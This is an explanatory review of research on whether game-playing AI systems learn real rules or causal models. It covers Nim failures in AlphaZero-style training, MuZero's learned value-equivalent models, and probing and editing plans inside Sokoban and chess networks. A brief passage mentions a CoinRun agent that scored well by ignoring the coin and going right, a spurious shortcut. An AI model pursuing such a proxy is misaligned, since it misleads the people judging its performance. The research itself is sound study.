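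A high rating against its own earlier versions doesn't even establish that a program is a champion, because a different opponent might still beat it. Similarly, Riis said in a statement from Queen Mary University of London that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

### When search cannot repair the networks

On the five-heap starting board, the policy network gave a prior of 97.9% to the winning move, which is to take all nine counters from the last heap. But Zhou and Riis also tested a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9. There, the policy network gave a prior of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The search had tried the winning move once after 65,536 simulations and about nine times after more than four million.

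Only 2,880 positions can arise from that board, so a program that worked through them all would find the winning move almost immediately. The search had an exact transition model and more than enough simulations, but its networks kept directing it to other moves. The value network correctly rated the position after the policy's top-ranked move as bad for the program. The search still didn't settle on the winning move, possibly because the value network had learned to rate nearly every unfamiliar position as a win for the player to move. It would then rate the position after any move, including the winning one, as good for the opponent.

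The search settings may have contributed to the failure. Zhou and Riis started the exploration factor in the selection formula at 0.25, which gives untried moves less weight than MuZero's 1.25. They report that fixed values between 1 and 3 worked poorly.

Search did find the winning move in a six-heap position. The policy's four most probable moves all lost, but its probabilities were spread more evenly, with 47.4% on the top move. The winning move received 53.7% of the search visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after about four million.

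On the seven-heap starting board, the networks gave the search almost no guidance, because the priors were nearly uniform and the values were close to zero. The winning moves there are to take 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11 or 11 from the heap of 13. (Zhou and Riis list the first as taking 7, which leaves a nonzero nim-sum and is probably an error.) After four million simulations, the other two winning moves had received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. An even split among the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%.

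### How the training loop stalls

Like KataGo, the Nim program learns from its own searches and games. Better networks should improve the search, which should then produce better training data for the networks.

If the value network gives every position roughly the same value, the first term of the selection formula no longer separates good moves from bad ones. The search then spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so the policy network learns to reproduce the priors it already gave. The exception is near the end of a game, where the search can reach the true result.

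The lessons for the value network also become unreliable. Training labels every position with the eventual winner, but after many poor moves the eventual winner may not be the player who should have won. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, illustrates the effect with a simplified model in which each of L moves independently has a probability ε of reversing the result. The final result then matches the correct one with probability

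(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᴸ) / 2

If a game lasted 16 moves, about the length of a random seven-heap game, and each move had a 10% chance of reversing the result, the labels would be right only 51% of the time. Real mistakes don't follow this model exactly, because a player who is losing can't make the position worse.

Training for games such as Go also starts with noisy labels, but networks can improve by learning rough clues that carry over to new positions. In Nim, learning to play the endings correctly helps a network little on larger boards unless it finds the general rule.

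### Is the network or the training method to blame?

Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board. In one, they replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's. Self-play therefore produced useful training data on this board, but the network learned less from it than the table did.

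The value table did no better than the value network. Zhou and Riis suggest that values are easier to generalise than moves. Another possible explanation is the large share of winning positions, which makes high value accuracy easy to reach.

In the other experiment, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy was then always to take a single counter, which leaves as many future turns as possible. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. This shows that the network could read the board and learn a strategy from self-play, but the new game is a weak test of the parity explanation. Taking one counter is always best, so the program no longer needs to evaluate the position. A harder game without parity would have been a better comparison.

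Neither control covered seven heaps, where the program did worst. If each of 500 training rounds used 100 games, the program would have played 50,000 games on that board, compared with KataGo's 57 million. It would have seen about 800,000 positions, including repeats, out of 645,120 possible ones. A lookup table would also have learned poorly from so few visits per position. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim, and their results don't rule out success with far more training.

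### Parity in chess

Zhou and Riis also looked for parity problems in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. They examined a position with kings and a few pawns in which the pawn moves on one side of the board work like a small game of Nim. The policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the value network gave the winning move a 90.3% chance of success, and the search corrected the policy after a few simulations.

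In another position, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after more than a million simulations. This is a serious blind spot, but Zhou and Riis don't show that parity caused it. The chess evidence supports the general point that a policy network can mislead a search, but it adds only a little to the case about parity.

### Other encodings, architectures and training methods

A neural network can represent the winning rule, at least on small boards. In Garrido Merchán's *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a language model wrote the weights of a network with 4,323 parameters that plays three-heap Nim perfectly. The construction adds two binary digits without carrying by using this identity:

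a ⊕ b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

ReLU is a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If both digits are 1, the formula gives 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. The result involved no training, so it shows that suitable weights exist but not that self-play would find them.

Riis proves that a network of reasonable size cannot compute parity for arbitrarily many heaps if the number of layers and the range of the weights and thresholds stay fixed. Ordinary networks don't meet all these restrictions, so the proof doesn't explain why the program failed on seven heaps.

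Riis also tested whether better inputs and labels would help. He used 20 heaps of up to 15 counters each, wrote their sizes in binary and trained an ordinary feedforward network on a million positions labelled with every winning move. The network chose a winning move about 8% of the time, while a random legal move would win about 7% of the time by a rough count. Noisy labels and the earlier encoding therefore cannot be the whole problem.

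With the previous position added to the input, the network's accuracy rose to 54% after 23 passes through the data and to more than 99.9% by the end. In these examples, the opponent had always just moved from a position with a nim-sum of zero, so the new nim-sum could be computed from the one heap that changed, without combining all 20. For example, if the heaps are 3, 5 and 6 and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, the new nim-sum is 5 ⊕ 4 = 1, and reducing the 3 to 2 restores zero. This shortcut cannot find the first winning move from an arbitrary board. Riis also reports only one training run.

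Riis also trained a network to imitate four simple strategies, each designed so that the result of a simulated game would reveal part of the nim-sum. For instance, if both players always take one counter, the winner depends on whether the total number of counters is odd or even, which gives the nim-sum's last digit. By combining simulations of all four strategies, the program correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 76.8% using one strategy alone. Riis supplied the strategies, so the program did not have to discover them.

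These results came from supervised training with much more help than self-play provides. Riis leaves open whether an AlphaZero-style program could find any of these methods on its own. Zhou and Riis did not test several options, including networks that ignore the order of the heaps and Gumbel AlphaZero, a version with a different search method. In a message quoted by Mossakowski in *AI Challenge* (2017), a mailing-list discussion, Joe Shipman suggested a harder test, in which self-play programs would face dozens or hundreds of heaps without being given the sizes in binary.

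## MuZero and the model it learns for itself

AlphaGo, KataGo and the Nim programs search with the exact rules of their games. DeepMind's MuZero instead searches with a transition model it learns from experience. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57 Atari video games used as a standard test for learning agents.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that MuZero learned how the games work. Its training only requires the model to predict rewards, values and moves, and later experiments found that those predictions are reliable mainly for the kind of play that produced the training data.

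### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to compute the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and stop when the game ends. MuZero's search relies on a neural network's predictions instead, and it receives the list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the search tree, it can try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game.

The model consists of three functions:

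s⁰ = h(observations so far)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of a video game, into an array of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f gives a policy and a value for any hidden state. To consider jumping and then moving left, MuZero applies h to the last few screens, then g with "jump", then g with "left", and finally f to the resulting hidden state, without producing a picture of the screens in between.

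For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, computes the hidden state at the start and applies g to the next five actions that the agent really took. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, adds up three errors at each step:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

MuZero's reward target is the reward the game gave. The value target is the final result in board games, while in Atari it is the sum of the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target is the share of search visits each action received. Training also applies a small penalty to large weights.

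MuZero's loss does not compare predicted screens or boards with real ones, whereas many other world models are trained to predict images. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state need not match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct an observation. The model therefore does not have to represent irrelevant detail. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a communications network served by drones, where a model that predicts users' coordinates accurately but misses their connection delays is no use for controlling the network.

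### Value equivalence

The theory behind this approach comes from *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020). It relies on the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, the update is

(T_π v)(s) = expected value of r + γv(s′)

where the policy chooses the action in s and γ is the discount. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in the set.

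A model can therefore be value equivalent for one set of policies and wrong for others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the range of value-equivalent models shrinks as the set of policies and functions grows, until only the true dynamics remain.

A value-equivalent model can be deterministic even when its environment is random. Suppose an action leads to a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0, with equal probability. A deterministic model can predict a single hidden state worth 0.5, although neither outcome has that value. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under some continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead in a random environment.

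They also show that MuZero's kind of loss can push a model that does represent chance away from the correct odds. In this example, a model that drew wins and losses at random with the right odds would have an average squared error of 0.5, while one that always predicted 0.5 would have an average of 0.25. Both have the right expected value, but training favours the one that always predicts 0.5. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its model is deterministic.

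### The gate and the lamp

This invented example shows what the loss can miss. An agent faces a closed gate with a button and a lamp beside it, and earns a reward of 1 for walking through the gate. Pressing the button lights the lamp and opens the gate. In world A, the button is wired to both the lamp and the gate. In world B, it is wired only to the lamp, and a light sensor opens the gate when the lamp comes on.

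World A: Lamp = Button, Gate = Button

World B: Lamp = Button, Gate = Lamp

The agent can also unscrew the bulb, but its trained policy is to press the button and walk.

| Events | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent presses the button and walks | 1 | 1 |
| The agent presses the button, unscrews the bulb and walks | 1 | 0 |
| The bulb burns out, then the agent presses the button and walks | 1 | 0 |

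While the agent follows its trained policy, every screen, action and reward is the same in both worlds. Any given model therefore has the same loss in both, so training can't determine which mechanism is right. A loss based on predicting screens would not help with these data either. Representing the lamp would not even lower MuZero's loss.

A single attempt at unscrewing the bulb would produce data that distinguish the worlds. The worlds are value equivalent for the policy of pressing and walking, at least in the states it reaches, but they are no longer equivalent when a policy that unscrews the bulb is added. MuZero explores by choosing some actions at random, but in Atari it reduces this randomness during training, and it stores only recent play.

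Even if the model learned that unscrewing the bulb loses the reward, it might represent this only as an effect of that action, like the agent in the gas grill example. It could then still predict a reward after the bulb burned out by itself. Before the agent presses the button, a burnt-out bulb looks just like a working bulb that is off, so the model would receive the same input as before.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar actions

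*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how close real MuZero agents come to value equivalence. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained another 30 on a spacecraft-landing game, Lunar Lander, with its random effects removed, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total from the true simulator.

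When the models evaluated the agent's own policy, their error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, no longer than the sequences used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had generated their data.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error tended to be.

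No sensible agent would choose some of these sequences, so errors on them might do little harm. He and colleagues therefore also used models saved at different stages of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. These errors matter more for planning, because a search can't identify a better policy if the model underestimates its value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

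*AnyGoal* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer world models of several other kinds. The models consistently failed on tasks that combined familiar states and actions in ways that were rare in the expert demonstrations they were trained on. One model trained on Push-T, a block-pushing task, did poorly on Avoid-T, which required only familiar movement in two dimensions.

### How the policy keeps search on familiar ground

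He and colleagues next tested whether a search with the learned model could find good actions. They replaced the value network with simulated random play inside the model, so that the value network could not make up for the model's errors. In one version, the search used the agent's policy as its prior over actions. In the other, which they called free search, every action had the same prior.

| Game | Free search with the learned model | Search guided by the policy, with the learned model |
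|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the true simulator | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy alone, with enough simulations |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy alone |

The improvements over the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were also much smaller than those the true simulator made possible.

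Guidance helps because a search may never try an action with a low prior, as in the example with moves A, B and C, whereas a search without guidance soon tries every action. For example, if four actions had equal priors and every simulation returned 0.5, the search would try all four within about the first ten of the 50 simulations that MuZero uses per search in Atari.

The policy learns to imitate the agent's past searches, and those searches also chose the actions in the training data. The model has therefore usually been trained on the results of actions to which the policy assigns a high probability. When He and colleagues tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, search guided by the policy stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than unguided search did, and the model's predictions were more accurate along the paths that the guided search simulated.

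In Nim, misleading priors kept the search away from winning moves that it could have confirmed using the exact rules. In MuZero, priors can also keep the search from acting on the model's worst predictions, but this hides the model's errors without correcting them. The priors also make the search unlikely to find a good action that the policy rarely chooses.

Jinke He and colleagues suggest that MuZero may succeed less because it plans than because its model helps it represent values and policies. They tested it on only two small control tasks and one Atari game, and they caution against extending the results to agents trained with additional losses.

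### Turning hidden states back into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden states more directly. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. They used 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones even when the dynamics function ran from the opening position to the end of the game, although they became blurry and had some mistakes. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures matched well for five steps, the length used in training, and then drifted. Pictures were also worse for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered.

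In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when reconstructing the current screen. The ball largely determines what happens next, so its absence could be a serious gap in the model. But the ball is only a few pixels wide, and the hidden state may have encoded it without the decoder recovering it. Training with a decoder also encourages a network to keep visual detail, so these hidden states may contain more of the scene than those of an ordinary MuZero agent.

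The search trees in Gomoku included illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, which produced blurry boards. Some branches continued after a player had won, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. The model can therefore keep predicting the right winner without representing a possible position.

Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. In Go, the value estimates along a simulated line were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their average was more accurate than a typical single estimate. Averaging would not correct an error that is always in the same direction, such as predicting that the gate will open after the bulb has burned out.

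### Longer searches in Go and in Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then let it search for up to ten seconds. Its play kept improving with longer searches, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched for the same time using the true rules. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, up to about 100 simulations, after which performance levelled off and fell a little. Guei and colleagues similarly found that larger searches helped in Go and Gomoku, but that searches with thousands of simulations lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

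Search improved MuZero's play less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the Atari model is probably less accurate than the Go model, which could explain the difference. Many Atari games may also have left less room for improvement, because MuZero already played them well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) measured the benefits of search during training and during play separately. The eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go. Scores were scaled so that an untrained policy scored 0% and full MuZero 100%. Agents that looked only one step ahead in training and used no search in play had a median score of 46.7%, while agents that used full search in training but none in play reached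 90.3%. A separate comparison found that search during play added 7.4 percentage points. It helped strongly only in 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, the median score rose by only about two points. This is consistent with He and colleagues' results, because the search still used the trained value network and policy. On familiar tasks, those networks already lead to good actions, so a better model adds little.

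Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which examines every action without using the policy. Performance collapsed even with the true simulator. Because the simulator's predictions were exact, the errors must have come from the value function, which was probably less accurate after actions the agent rarely took. The policy therefore protects MuZero from errors in its value function as well as in its transition model.

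### New mazes, levels and tasks

Hamrick and colleagues tested planning in new surroundings by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman, and then putting them in new mazes. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But even with the simulator, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes. Better predictions of what each action did could not make up for a policy and value function that didn't suit the new mazes.

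*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and were tested on new ones. Scores range from 0 to 1. The comparison agent used Q-learning, which learns a value for each action directly from experience.

| Agent | Average score on new levels |
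|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also trains a value-equivalent model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also learns to reconstruct the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns to tell true future screens from unrelated ones | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also learns to predict its own future hidden states | 0.64 |

Training a model without planning with it accounted for 0.09 of the 0.14 difference between Q-learning and MuZero. Learning to predict seems to have improved the network's representation of the current screen. The additional training in the last three rows is self-supervised, so its targets come from the observations and not from rewards. It helped little when agents trained on only 10 levels, but a lot when they trained on 100 or more.

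Anand and colleagues also trained decoders on two of the games. In Chaser, the decoder could recover the character's exact position on the current screen from ordinary MuZero's hidden state, but not its exact position five steps ahead. With the reconstruction loss, the model could predict the position over several steps. So in practice, rewards alone may not teach a network everything that matters for the task.

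The new Procgen levels came from the same generator as the training levels. In CoinRun, one of the 16 games, an agent could do well on new levels by ignoring the coin and going right, as Langosco and colleagues' agent did. A high Procgen score shows that an agent copes with new layouts, but the agent may still rely on spurious cues of this kind.

MuZero generalized much less well to new tasks. Anand and colleagues trained it to control a simulated robot arm in Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks. After training on ten tasks, it succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% of attempts at new ones. With 45 training tasks, the rates were 77.2% and 17.7%. Adding the reconstruction loss made little difference.

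Anand and colleagues suggest that the model may focus too much on features that earned rewards in the training tasks. However, the agent also had to work out what each new task required, so its low success rate doesn't show that it mispredicted how the arm would move.

Later programs have added prediction losses to MuZero's design. EfficientZero, for example, trains its predicted hidden states to match those computed from real later screens. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, EfficientZero reached human-level performance in Atari after only two hours of play. But the survey also lists the build-up of prediction errors over long horizons as a persistent limitation of world models in reinforcement learning.

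### Why good play is weak evidence of causal knowledge

MuZero's model contains some causal information because it learns from the results of the agent's own actions. This information is most accurate for short sequences of familiar actions. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards suggest that the model also captures much of how moves change the position. But its training doesn't require it to represent the button, the lamp and the gate as separate variables, or to predict what would happen if one of the links between them broke.

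Good play provides little evidence that the model has learned more than this. In many Atari games, the policy network can score highly with almost no use of the dynamics function. When MuZero searches, the policy keeps it near actions whose results appeared in its training data, so large model errors elsewhere may never affect the score. In either world, the agent at the gate would earn full reward even if its model ignored the lamp.

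The tests by He and colleagues are more informative because they compare the model's predictions with the real results of actions that the agent would rarely take. A more direct test of causal knowledge would change one rule of a game after training, make the change visible to the agent, and check whether the model revises only the predictions that depend on that rule. None of these experiments did this. The new mazes and levels changed the layout but kept the rules, and the new robot tasks changed the goal but not how the arm moved.

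## Sokoban and chess networks that plan without explicit search

MuZero learns its own model, but its programmers still wrote the tree search that uses it. Other networks have no search algorithm or separate transition model, yet researchers have found signs that they look ahead. The best evidence comes from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban and from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. In both cases, researchers found a representation of future moves inside the network, edited it, and saw the network's choices change.

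### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In this invented level, # is a wall, @ is the player, $ is a box and a dot is a target.

```
##########
#   ######
#   ######
# @$.  $.#
#   ######
#   ######
##########
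```

Pushing the nearer box right puts it on a target immediately but blocks the corridor, so the player can never reach the farther box. The solution is to push the nearer box up or down, go through the corridor to deal with the farther box, then come back for the nearer one.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban levels with four boxes. Its memory is a stack of grids laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers update their memory in three rounds, called ticks, before each move. The training was model-free, meaning it used rewards to adjust the network's policy and value estimates and did not train it to predict the next board.

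After training on 900,000 levels, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels from the same generator, while an agent designed to run forward simulations solved 84%. DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by such behaviour rather than by what happens inside the network, so their results did not show whether the agent forms plans or relies on heuristics that improve with extra computation.

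### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They guessed that it would represent two things about every square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction

The possible answers to each question are the four directions and "never". The right answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers labelled the squares after each episode ended.

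They then trained 160-parameter probes, each of which read the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. These probes predicted the answers far better than similar probes given the board itself. Such a small probe could hardly have computed the agent's future path, so the network must have done most of that computation.

When Bush and colleagues decoded every square at once, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. In some levels, the network first represented a short route that would have trapped the agent, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

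Bush and colleagues chose these examples by hand, but they also measured the effect across 1,000 episodes. The decoded plans predicted the agent's later behaviour more and more accurately during five extra steps of standing still. They also built levels like the one in the diagram, with corridors of four different lengths. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, but three for those with the longest. This fits the idea that a route grows backward from the far end of the corridor, so it takes longer to reach the entrance of a long one.

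### Changing the plan

The next step was to edit these plans to test whether the network uses them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) credit this kind of test to Li and colleagues, who developed it in 2022 on Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers have since disputed whether Othello-GPT learned general rules for updating the board or many local heuristics.

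Bush and colleagues edited the DRC agent's memory by adding the vector that a probe had learned for a given answer:

new memory at a square = old memory at that square + vector for the chosen answer

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

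| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the edits seem to have changed the whole plan and not just the next step. However, the test was fairly easy to pass, because each level offered two clear alternatives and the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step.

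Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on their own DRC agent, using 24,000 data points from difficult levels. Their edits to the direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits were for pushes that would have got a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end, the rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

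The network may therefore plan mainly where the boxes should go and work out the agent's steps afterwards. Bush and colleagues suspect the same, because the plans they decoded had far fewer mistakes about boxes than about the agent's steps. Edits to the agent's path may have worked so well in the handcrafted levels because the agent had only one other route.

### Pacing and extra thinking time

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined why standing still at the start helps the agent. Six extra steps of standing still raised the success rate by 4.7%. When the agent failed a level that it could solve with these extra steps, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. During the extra steps, the decoded plan became longer and more accurate.

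The agent often gave itself extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching any boxes. Most of these cycles began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor, and the plan improved about 60% faster per step during cycles than at other times. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers conclude that training rewarded circling, despite the small penalty for each step, because it gives the network time to finish its plan.

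Bush and colleagues think the agent searches, since it seems to reject bad routes and replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best, and they found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan. The thinking time a level needed also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines. They have low confidence in this view, because the network may evaluate plans in a way that their probes missed. There is strong evidence that a plan guides the agent, but much weaker evidence that the agent compares complete plans.

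### Larger levels and moving walls

The last stage of the DRC network accepts only 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simple readout based on their probes, which let the rest of the network run on boards of any size. They tested the modified network on levels from a different collection.

| Board size | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 (45%) |
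| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as the training levels, so the planning mechanism extends beyond the boards it was trained on. The falling success rate is hard to interpret, because larger levels are often harder and the new readout was imperfect. A simpler test used zigzag levels, which are long but straightforward. The network solved all of them up to 15 × 15. From 16 × 16 onwards it failed no matter how much thinking time it had, a limit that a general route-finding procedure would not have.

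Bush and colleagues changed the walls while the network was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another route in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it updated its plan in three examples and kept the old route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop improving them. Missing a shortcut in Sokoban adds only a few steps, but it means that the network's plan can be out of date even when its input shows the new layout.

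### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally uses its network inside a Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network alone, which is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network was trained to imitate the results of searches that used an earlier network, but in this study it chose moves without tree search.

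The network is a transformer that stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn separately. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the checkmate on h4, so a network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

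To test this, the researchers slightly altered each position, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activity for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. Copying the activity for the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

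Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. A probe could read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy.

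The puzzles were unusually likely to need look-ahead. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

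*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the probes were much less accurate at that distance. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents both. But the mechanism varied with the pattern of moves. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move went elsewhere. In some other patterns, no single head had much effect. The network may therefore use several mechanisms, each suited to particular tactics.

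### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles, since the third move's square still had an unusually large influence and cutting the same attention link still made the correct move less likely.

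About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but the edit probably does more than remove an obstacle, because in a separate set of 10,000 puzzles the edited network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. In all, it newly solved 519 puzzles and no longer solved 129. Making the network more aggressive is likely to help in puzzles because the best move is often a sacrifice.

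The training method would not have favoured these errors. When the researchers ran the search used in training on the lost puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Such positions probably never came up in training, where preferring safe moves usually works. In these positions, the network predicts the consequences well enough but still chooses the wrong move. Leela's full program can correct many of these mistakes, but only with more search.

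### What an edit can prove

Bush and colleagues' edits show that the stored route influences the agent's decisions, but not that the route would stay correct if the game changed. The researchers also choose which concepts to look for, so an edit can only test a description they already have in mind.

None of these Sokoban or chess studies changed how the boxes or pieces move, so they don't show whether the networks could adjust to a new rule. Suppose every pushed box slid two squares instead of one. Writing "never" along the short route would probably still send the trained agent the long way round, but its plan would predict the wrong positions for the boxes, and it might push them past their targets.

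Bush and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave the network levels with boxes and targets but no player. The network still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, although in some levels the plan later disappeared. They take this as evidence of a search procedure that works in very unfamiliar levels. However, a box in Sokoban moves only when the player pushes it, so the network was planning movements that were impossible in those levels.

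## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

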